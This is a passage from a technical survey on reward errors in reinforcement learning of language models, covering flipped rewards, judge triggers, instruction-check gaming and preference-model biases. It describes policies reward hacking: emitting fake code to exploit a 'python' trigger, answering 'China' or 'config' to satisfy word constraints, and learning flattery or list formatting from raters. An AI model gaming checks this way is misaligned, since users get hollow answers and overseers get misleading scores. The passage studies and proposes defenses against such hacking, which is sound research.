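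Gupta and Joshi, who survey 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring, also describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of groups. Late in training, the average score with correct rewards was 89.0 out of 100. The score was less than one point lower with up to 20% of groups reversed, and about two points lower at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the loss there could be larger than one point.

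Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. At a rate of 20%, four updates in five move the policy in the right direction and one moves it equally far in the wrong direction. The average update is therefore 0.6 times the clean one, which again equals $J$. Reversing individual responses instead mixes good and bad responses within a group. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual responses reversed and 0.891 with whole groups reversed, although only two runs support the first figure. Lv and colleagues chose not to reverse individual responses because they expected this only to slow training. Their 40% figure may therefore describe the less harmful kind of noise.

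Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, from 5% to 50% each. Peak scores ranged from 0.781, with both rates at 50%, to 0.906. The peak was 0.878 with a false-positive rate of 50% and a false-negative rate of 5%, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. The design can't show whether false positives do more harm, because it gave both kinds of error the same effect on training. A simulated false-positive event turned every failed test in the group into a pass, so all the responses received the same reward and the policy learned nothing from them. A false-negative event turned every pass into a failure, with the same result. If $a$ and $b$ are the two rates, the advantages stay intact with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, reverse with probability $ab$, and otherwise vanish. Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the difference of 0.018 probably reflects chance,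 since each setting had essentially one run.

The trained model scored 0.781 even though $J$ was zero, compared with 0.487 for the untrained model. The noise did not affect one part of the reward, a penalty for omitting the code block, so the policy could still learn to format its answers. The same penalty may explain some of the apparent tolerance at lower noise rates.

There is less evidence on open-ended requests. Lv and colleagues trained policies on requests for general help, using reward models that agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by only a net 4% of comparisons, but was clearly better than the one trained with the 65% model. The three reward models were snapshots from a single training run, so they may have differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as the number.

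In the experiments that reversed rewards, chance decided which ones were wrong, so the policy had no mistake to learn.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on the request and the response. Judge bias is one source of systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

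$J$ can mislead when a policy can exploit the scorer's errors. In a hypothetical example, a policy does sums in two ways. On 90% of attempts it works step by step and is right 20% of the time. On the other 10% it writes imitation Python code and is right 5% of the time. The scorer accepts every correct answer, but also anything containing the word "python". At the start, the scorer's FPR is about 12% and its $J$ is 0.88, better than the exact check in the earlier comparison. But the scorer rewards step-by-step work on one attempt in five and imitation code every time, so training favours the code. Once the policy writes nothing else, its accuracy is 5%, the scorer's FPR is 100% and $J$ is zero.

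In this example, $J$ never becomes negative, yet the policy gets worse. The derivation assumed that all bad responses have the same chance of earning a reward, but here a bad response earns one if and only if it contains the trigger.

Egashira and colleagues observed this kind of collapse in training. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the correct answer and could plant errors in the scorer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was right 20.6% of the time before training and 85.6% after training with a correct scorer. When the scorer also accepted any response containing "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, because the model had learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word but still mostly did the sum properly, and final accuracy was 64.3%. When the scorer instead accepted a random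 50% of wrong answers, final accuracy was 82.2%.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They calculate each response's advantage using the correct rewards, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger. If a group of four has true advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, a phrase that appears only in the two correct responses has a conditional advantage of +1. A phrase in one correct and one incorrect response has a value of 0. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word triggers, all of which appeared in 5% to 15% of responses at the start. Four examples show the pattern:

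| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually accompanied sound reasoning. Training made both these phrases and correct answers more common, until nearly every response earned a reward and the policy had little left to learn from. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same negative conditional advantage but opposite outcomes. The rarer phrase disappeared as the policy learned to answer correctly, while the more common one received enough undeserved credit to dominate the responses, and the model ended up repeating its prompt instead of answering.

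A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When "python" earned its undeserved reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger, and training went almost as well as with a correct scorer. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only on the correct rewards, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works. A better explanation may be that the policy learns whichever is rewarded more often, using the trigger or answering correctly. A trigger that is rewarded half the time has the advantage only while the policy's attempts to answer correctly succeed less than half the time. Qwen was already right 53.3% of the time when it sampled its answers more conservatively, so it needed little improvement to reach that point.

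Other runs confirm that the overall error rate is a poor guide:

- **Fewer errors can do more harm.** One scorer accepted wrong answers within a fixed distance of the correct one, on either side. Another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided scorer made strictly fewer errors at the start but trained worse policies, perhaps because it consistently rewarded overestimates or underestimates.
- **A very high error rate can do little harm.** One scorer rejected every answer in English, so its initial FNR was close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B, the other model, inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then learned to do the sums.
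- **The same error can harm one policy and not another.** Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it.

When the errors were milder, using a correct scorer on every tenth step made the shortfall temporary instead of permanent. Egashira and colleagues had to use one on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

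### A systematic error that training did not amplify

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, and naturally occurring errors may be harder to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied programming problems whose original tests, about three per problem, accept some wrong programs. These errors are systematic, since the same wrong program passes the same tests every time. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on about 105 tests per problem, keeping everything else the same.

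During training, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the larger set of tests. The larger set then scored both groups of models on new problems, where those trained on the original tests did only 0.20 points worse, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points. About half of the apparently undeserved rewards went to wrong programs, and most of the rest reflected faults in the larger set or in how it ran.

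False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded responses early in training and 15.2% late, and Zhang also found that the untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. The policy was not learning to exploit the tests, probably because no single trick worked on every problem. A program that wrongly passes the tests for one problem is useless on the next, whereas "python" earned a reward on every sum. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models or longer runs could still learn to exploit such tests.

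### Is a judge worse than its error rate suggests?

These results support an argument against taking a judge's error rate at face value:

1. A judge's errors are systematic, because they follow features of the response.
2. A policy can learn to produce some of the features that earn undeserved credit.
3. As those features spread, the false-positive rate in training rises above the rate measured beforehand.
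4. Therefore a judge is a worse training signal than its measured error rate suggests.

There is evidence that judges err systematically in both open-ended writing and mathematics. For example, judges that prefer padded answers do so across many requests. Gupta and Joshi also report that single symbols and stock openings raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Judges make random errors too. Their systematic false negatives probably matter less, since a policy can learn to avoid them.

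The evidence that policies can reach the triggers comes mainly from mathematics and other questions with known answers. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted them. In another, on mathematics problems, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge marked correct. But the instruction-tuned Qwen model never found the trigger "python", and in the rubric-based experiment with eight planted judge biases, the policy never exploited two of them. The claim therefore holds for some features and some policies, and nobody can predict which ones.

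Evidence that the false-positive rate then rises comes mostly from mathematics too, and Zhang's result on code is a counterexample. Measuring the rise requires a correct verdict on every response, which is available for arithmetic problems but not for tasks such as writing a letter. The range of models is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Only experiments that add errors to instruction-following rewards can show whether the rate rises there too.

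The damage may be milder in open-ended writing. Warm phrases and extra detail probably appear more often in good letters than in bad ones, which would give them a positive conditional advantage. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, triggers of that kind usually stopped progress early instead of destroying the policy's ability. A phrase that replaces the substance of a letter would be more dangerous.

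Error rates still matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They conclude that the kind of error determines what sort of outcome to expect, and the rate determines how much harm the errors do.

The argument also applies to exact checks. A deterministic program repeats its mistakes, so the false positives behind the 18.8% figure are systematic, and a policy may be able to find them. A $J$ of 0.762 against 0.159 favours the exact check as long as training doesn't make either scorer's errors more common. If it does, the safer scorer is the one whose mistakes the policy is less able to reproduce, which $J$ does not measure.

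## What exact checks leave out

Some exact checks make far fewer mistakes than the 18.8% figure suggests. In an audit for *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, a human annotator assessed responses without seeing the checking program's verdicts and agreed with all 53 of its passes. With so few cases, the true share of wrong passes could still be about 5%. But the annotator assessed only whether each response satisfied a particular constraint, not whether it answered the prompt, which also matters to the person who wrote it.

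Training can turn an exact check from an excellent measure of whether a reply follows the whole prompt into a useless one, without any change to the check's code. Suppose the policy writes 100 replies to the late customer. Forty pass all three exact checks, and 38 of those deal with the complaint. That leaves 62 bad replies, two of which pass, so the false-positive rate is 3% and $J$ is 0.97. Now suppose that after training all 100 replies pass, but only 60 deal with the complaint. All 40 bad replies pass, so the false-positive rate is 100% and $J$ is zero, even though every verdict on the word limit, the keyword and the exclamation marks is still correct.

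### Training on checks alone

Pyatkin and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of such training. They had found that most models overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types, so they built IFBench to test constraints that the models had not been trained on. Its 58 constraint types include keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions and using only words whose lengths are prime numbers. Most of its 300 prompts combine a constraint with a real user's unpublished chatbot request, and people checked that the two were compatible.

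For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraint types, called IFTrain, and added IFEval's 25. They attached several constraints at a time to requests from Tulu 3's training data, leaving out contradictory combinations. Most experiments used GRPO on 60,000 to 100,000 of these prompts, with exact checks as the only source of reward. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than with up to three, even though IFBench prompts never have more than two.

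One starting point was Tulu-3-8B-DPO, a version of Tulu 3 that has been through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, but not through reinforcement learning. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, so training on some constraints helped with others. However, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusting for length. The model lost more than a third of its score, although Pyatkin and colleagues write that the training "slightly harms" it. Scores for school mathematics (84.3 to 83.2) and general knowledge (68.7 to 66.4) changed much less, so the model had probably not become less capable in general.

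Performance on other measures may fall further as training optimizes more strongly for the checks. The original reinforcement learning stage of Tulu 3 gained little on IFEval and raised AlpacaEval 2 by one point. *Tulu 3* reports that some runs reached 84.8 on IFEval but tended to do worse on other measures.

Pyatkin and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well responses answered the IFEval and IFBench prompts with the constraints removed. On both benchmarks, it rated responses from before the training higher than those from after it. They print one extreme response to a question about how much a flower shop should cut its price to maximise daily profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, "interview" at least five times, six highlighted sections, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". A little algebra gives the answer, a cut of 19.6 yuan. The model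 instead wrote the five required words in bold, over and over.

Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints can seem contrived, and the word "shoulder" is clearly irrelevant to a pricing problem. People setting their own constraints probably choose ones that suit the task, so the loss could be smaller in everyday use.

*LIFT* reports a similar collapse in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on IFTrain's checks. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum, and the median answer to held-out prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words but still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times, the model answered "China" and received full marks.

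Developers still train on checks alone. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes 1,400 steps of instruction-following training with deterministic checks and partial credit, intended to avoid reward hacking. Such checks remove the biases of a learned scorer, but "China" exploits an incomplete criterion, which a deterministic program applies as faithfully as any other. Some evidence also favours training on hard constraints alone, which *Precision over Diversity* (2026) found generalised better than training on a mixture of hard and soft ones.

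### A preference score for responses that pass

To restore the missing incentive, Pyatkin and colleagues added a score from a preference reward model, but only for responses that had already earned something from the exact checks. If $V$ is the reward from the checks and $S$ is the preference score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

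They set the threshold at 7 because that was close to the reward model's average score.

Suppose the word limit is the only constraint on the customer reply, so $V$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With invented preference scores, three replies would earn these rewards:

| Reply | $V$ | $S$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly letter of 110 words that deals with the complaint | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| "Refund." | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
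| An equally good letter of 130 words | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The empty reply, "Refund.", still outscores the good letter that runs ten words over. If all three responses are in one GRPO group, their advantages are about +1.37, −0.39 and −0.98, so "Refund." becomes less likely. If the group contains only "Refund." and the overlong letter, their advantages are +1 and −1. Such a group is most likely when the constraint is so hard that the policy rarely satisfies it and answers well in the same response.

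Partial credit reduces the problem on prompts with several constraints. If $V$ is the fraction of constraints satisfied, a good letter that misses one of three earns 2/3 + 1, or about 1.67, while "Refund." still earns 0.5. "Refund." then outscores a good letter only when the letter misses every constraint.

After 1,100 steps with this reward, the model scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. Compared with training on checks alone, it avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept less than half the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The comparison is rough because this run also used fewer responses per prompt. *LIFT* criticises the preference score for rating general quality without separating whether a response does the task from whether it follows the constraints. Preference reward models also have faults that a policy can exploit.

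### The same trade-off in released models

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used IFBench's programs to check whether frontier models' responses met their constraints. They also had three LLM judges rate each response from 1 to 10 as an answer to the request without the constraint. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models answered well when the prompt had no constraint, and adding one lowered answer quality most for the models with the highest IFBench scores.

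DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, answered one request with an explanation that scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which satisfied the constraint but scored 2.00. A leaderboard that reports only constraint satisfaction would count the second reply as a success. According to Yoon and colleagues, the evaluation platform Artificial Analysis measures instruction following this way.

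Frontier models differ in too many ways for such a comparison to identify the cause. The OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison because its developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three matched pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers. But this stage also trained the models on other tasks, so the instruction checks may not be the only cause.

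### The factor that the check omits

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what is missing. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ a response. Then

$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x, y) \times p(y \mid x).$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The full rule also divides by the probability of the constraints given the request, but that is the same for every response, so it does not affect which one is best. The first factor represents whether the response satisfies the constraints, which an exact check measures. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone, which the reward from the check does not include.

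In one IFBench prompt, the user asks for an explanation of a Python function that uses no word more than five times. A model trained on exact checks answered "config". The first factor is 1, since the answer meets the constraint, but the second is tiny, because hardly anyone would explain a function that way.

To measure the second factor, Yoon and colleagues use the average log-probability per token under the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

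$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, computes the average log-probability of the response's tokens given the request but not the constraints. For Qwen3-1.7B, training on exact checks alone lowered this average from −1.50 to −5.91, so the typical token probability fell from about 22% to about 0.3%.

Yoon and colleagues tried to remedy this in Qwen3-1.7B by adding a bonus that grows with $\ell$, but the policy learned to write long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. The average log-probability rose to −0.68 and the average length from 485 tokens to 1,677. Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, slightly below the 2.16 that resulted from exact checks alone. The derivation treats $p(y \mid x)$ as a sign of a good answer, but it stops being a reliable one once training maximises it.

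### A bonus for answers of ordinary likelihood

CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, rewards responses for falling within a range of likelihoods. Before training, the original model writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraints in view and one without. Call their average log-probabilities $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, both measured on the request alone. Normally $\ell_0$ is the lower of the two, since a constraint pushes the model towards less natural text. With $r$ as the reward from the exact checks, a new response earns

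$$r_{\text{CALIF}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1. \end{cases}$$

A response that falls within the range but satisfies no constraints gets nothing. If the lower limit turns out to be higher than the upper limit, there is no bonus, and only the rule about exceeding $\ell_1$ applies.

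Suppose $\ell_0$ is −1.5 and $\ell_1$ is −1.0 for the customer prompt. A good letter within the word limit, with an average of −1.2, gets a reward of 1.1. "Refund.", with an average of perhaps −6, gets 1. A passing reply that repeats one polite sentence, with an average of −0.5, gets 0. The good letter of 130 words also gets 0, so CALIF, like the gated reward, ranks "Refund." above it.

Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward when nothing else separates the responses, as in a group of two good letters and two empty replies that all pass. In a group with one good letter, one empty reply and two failures, the advantages are about +1.09, +0.90, −1.00 and −1.00, so training reinforces the empty reply almost as strongly as the good letter. The bonus is therefore decisive only when most of the responses pass.

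Yoon and colleagues trained five models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. Training with exact checks alone raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98 to 44.93 but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. Training with CALIF raised satisfaction to 34.64, about 43% of the gain from exact checks, and quality to 4.59. On three other benchmarks, whose rubrics also cover requirements that no program can check, models trained with CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while those trained with exact checks alone did so in 14.

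Their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B compare several variants:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 |
| Exact checks alone | 41.44 | 2.16 |
| Exact checks with a strong drift penalty | 23.00 | 3.98 |
| Exact checks plus a direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 |
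| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 |

The drift penalty, usually called a KL penalty, left almost no improvement in constraint satisfaction when it was strong enough to preserve quality. This is probably because it applies to every change in behaviour, including those needed to satisfy constraints. CALIF preserved most of the original quality even without the penalty.

Without the lower limit, terse replies such as "config" also qualify for the bonus, so nothing prevents quality from falling. Without the upper limit, the policy starts to drift towards predictable text. The exact position of the limits matters less. When Yoon and colleagues estimated them from eight responses of each kind and made the range narrower or wider, quality stayed between 4.00 and 4.04.

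CALIF, though, defines good likelihoods by what the original model would have written. That may be enough to preserve quality, but it doesn't directly reward the policy for writing better answers than before. The upper limit on likelihood can also give a score of zero to a good, compliant response that is more predictable than the original model's sample.

### Whether the loss of quality is real

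All the quality scores in these experiments come from LLM judges. GPT-5.6 Sol alone rated the trained models on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. It also preferred CALIF's responses to those from training on exact checks in 78% of direct comparisons, counting ties as half. Because the same judge produced both results, any bias could affect both. For example, training on exact checks shortened responses, so a judge that equates length with depth would exaggerate how much that training reduced quality.

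The judge also receives the request without its constraints. A tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word must read oddly, and a judge that hasn't been given that constraint will score it lower, however well the model has done. Measured quality therefore inevitably falls somewhat when a model starts to obey a difficult constraint.

With exact checks alone, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the model satisfied the constraints both before and after training. With CALIF, it rose by 0.01 on these prompts. The model had already written compliant answers to them before training, so compliance did not require worse ones. The "config" reply belongs to this group, since the original model had explained the function within the same constraint and scored 7 out of 10.

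On prompts where the model went from failing to passing, quality fell by 2.05 points with exact checks alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. This comparison is weaker because the two methods succeeded on different prompts. CALIF turned fewer failures into passes, and its successes may have been the easier cases.

Yoon and colleagues also gave the 0.1 bonus to passing responses that an LLM judge rated above its average. They tried both the original model and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B as judges.

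| Model and bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B, judging itself | 28.11 | 4.64 |
| Tulu 3 8B, larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, judging itself | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, larger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 |

CALIF satisfied more constraints, while the judge bonuses gave higher quality in three of four cases. The judges that supplied the bonuses used the same prompt as the judge that measured quality, which gave the bonuses an advantage on that measure. On the wider set of 11 measures, CALIF did best on 10 for Tulu and seven for Qwen. It also needs less compute, because it adds only one pass through a model that training usually keeps in memory.

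### Making an answer a condition of the reward

CALIF uses likelihood to infer whether a response answers the request, while IFDecorator uses an LLM judge. IFDecorator reports policies that, when told to put a title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`, copied the placeholder instead of writing a title. A pattern match accepts this because it checks only the brackets. IFDecorator therefore adds IntentCheck, in which the judge checks whether the response fulfils the purpose of the instruction. A response earns a reward only if it passes IntentCheck, every script and every judged criterion.

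With a reliable judge, "Refund." would earn 0, the same as the good 130-word letter, so empty compliance would have no advantage over a good answer that misses the limit. However, more groups would consist entirely of zeros, which give GRPO no training signal. *IFDECORATOR* reduces this problem by choosing training prompts that a larger model passes on some, but no more than half, of its attempts.

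The method measures hacking with trip wires, which are prompts that invite known shortcuts. Programs then check the responses for copied placeholders, dummy list entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers. The results never enter the reward, so training does not reward the policy for evading the checks. When the reward came from scripts alone, the policy took a shortcut on 65.7% of trip-wire prompts at the peak. In the paper's main comparison, IntentCheck lowered the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. A drift penalty did not prevent hacking here either.

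Training without IntentCheck reached 90.0% on IFEval, but the model often took shortcuts. The full method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72.6% to 83.7%, and its average across 12 general benchmarks hardly changed. But trip wires catch only the shortcuts that someone has anticipated. "China" contains no placeholder, dummy list or repetition, so they could miss it.

Some evidence also suggests that IntentCheck does not fully protect content. On FollowBench, a separate benchmark that uses an LLM judge for open-ended questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on format instructions rose from 60.7% to 73.3% after training, but its score on content instructions fell from 57.6% to 48.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model improved slightly on content. Each score is based on a small number of prompts.

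*LIFT* also includes the request in the reward, by giving each section of a document its own content requirements. An LLM judge grades each requirement separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of these grades and the results of the exact checks. Suppose the customer reply had one word limit and three questions about its content, all with equal weight. "Refund." would earn at most 0.25 if it failed all three questions, while the good 130-word letter would earn 0.75. Unlike the other rewards, this one ranks a good letter that is slightly too long above an empty reply. That ranking may not suit every user, since a letter that exceeds a web form's limit may be useless.

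Training Qwen2.5-7B on these documents kept the median answer between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring response had fewer than 30 words. A version with ordinary prompts and no outline also avoided the collapse, which suggests that the content requirements prevented it, although that version's topics still differed from IFTrain's. The gains outside *LIFT*'s own benchmark were small, at 1.1 points on IFEval and 0.8 on IFBench.

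The content requirements also bring back a judge's errors. In a sample of 305 cases labelled by people, *LIFT*'s judge accepted 221 of the 227 responses that met the requirement and 45 of the 78 that did not, giving a false-positive rate of 58% and a $J$ of about 0.40. The sample was balanced by type of requirement and by an earlier judge's verdict, so the rates in training may differ. No collapse appeared within 390 steps, but the judge accepts so many failing responses that a model trained for longer could learn to exploit its errors.

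### Valid responses that a check rejects

Exact checks can also be too strict. *CAPITU*'s annotator disagreed with the program eight times, each time because the program had rejected a valid response. The program correctly passed 53 responses, so it rejected about 13% of those the annotator considered valid. Five of the eight rejections came from a bullet-list check whose randomly chosen minimum number of items did not match the prompt's wording. Another occurred because the program's list of Portuguese connectives was incomplete.

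The same imbalance appears in checkers that compare mathematical answers with a known solution. Gupta and Joshi report that almost everything these programs accept is correct, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. *TinyV* (2025) identifies differences in language, formatting and notation as the most common causes of these errors. A checker's settings also matter, since four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, all equivalent to the known solution.

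IFEval contains similar faults. One of its prompts requires the character "#" at least four times, but the original checker could count only the letters a to z. Another requires the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas without using commas. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) corrected these and other cases, including prompts that contradicted the settings of their checks.

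IFEval and IFBench avoid some false rejections by reporting a "loose" score, for which the program also checks the response without its first or last line and without certain font markers. A letter that breaks a rule only in an opening line such as "Here is your letter!" can then pass. But *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, used IFEval's strict version as a training reward and gave credit only if every constraint passed. If a response had to meet five independent constraints, each with a 5% chance of a false rejection, a fully compliant response would earn nothing about 23% of the time.

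The effect on training depends on whether the policy can avoid the rejection. If a check can never pass, as with the "#" prompt, an all-or-nothing reward gives every response in the group zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If a check rejects one valid format but accepts another, the policy can learn the accepted format, which does little harm unless the user wanted the other. A hidden minimum number of bullet points, like the one in *CAPITU*, is worse. Longer lists pass more often, so the policy would learn to write longer lists than users asked for.

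## What preference reward models learn, and what happens when they are maximised

A preference reward model can score qualities that exact checks miss, because it learns from people's choices between whole responses. Its score can therefore depend on anything that sways a reader, including how well a letter deals with the complaint, but also how long or flattering the letter is.

### From comparisons to a score

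Each training example consists of a prompt, a response that a rater chose and a response that the rater rejected. Write $r(a)$ for the model's score for response $a$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two such scores into the probability that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

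Training minimises the loss $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, averaged over all the comparisons.

Suppose the reward model gives a warm letter 1.5 and a curt one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the warm letter is 0.73. If the rater does, the loss is 0.31, and the update widens the gap a little. If the rater picks the curt letter, the loss is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap almost three times as strongly. When 70% of raters choose the warm letter, the updates balance at a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. The gap therefore reflects how reliably people choose one letter over the other, not how much better it is, so a letter that everyone finds very slightly better can end up with a much higher score.

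The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every response to that prompt doesn't change it. Scores for different prompts therefore need not share a zero point, which makes any fixed cut-off less reliable, such as the 7 in Pyatkin and colleagues' gated reward. Ordinary GRPO avoids this problem because it has no cut-off.

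### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that all raters share one scale of quality. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when raters' scales differ. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they were following. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the alternatives.

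Suppose 60% of raters rank three letters, from best to worst, as warm, formal, terse, and the other 40% rank them as formal, terse, warm.

| Letter | Beats warm | Beats formal | Beats terse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Formal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Terse | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The formal letter gets the highest score, although the warm one beats each of the others head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count. The formal letter's win could be defended as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but it is harder to defend scores that depend on which alternatives the developer happened to include. Removing the terse letter makes the warm one win by 60 to 40, even though every rater places the terse letter below the formal one.

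Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the majority pretended to like the formal letter least, the averages would be 60% for warm, 40% for formal and 50% for terse, so their favourite, the warm letter, would win.

A choice between two responses also doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one to the other. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly wealthy users who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose leaving it out makes 80% of users better off by 1 point and the other 20% worse off by 10 points. The average user is then 1.2 points worse off, but the comparisons still favour leaving it out by four to one. Fitting the model to numerical ratings would have preserved the average, assuming people rated on a common scale.

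The formula also assumes that raters' mistakes depend only on how close two responses are. Random lapses shrink the gap between two responses' scores without changing their order. If 90% of raters prefer one letter to another but a fifth of all raters answer at random, the preferred letter's share falls to 82% and the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. Systematic lapses can reverse the order, for instance when tired raters pick the longer letter without reading either one.

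Finally, the formula equates preference with quality. If raters knowingly choose the more flattering answer, the reward model learns to score flattery as quality, and more of the same comparisons only reinforce this.

### From raters' habits to the policy

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced several such habits from training data to finished models. They examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list-style formatting, raters had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

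They then tested four reward models trained on that collection, along with three LLM judges, on pairs of responses that a language model had rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1%. The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% does not by itself show amplification, because the two figures measure different things. When nothing else separates two responses, even a tiny bonus for lists decides nearly every pair. People also liked the lists in this test, so the models' choices differed from people's choices on only about 15% of those pairs.

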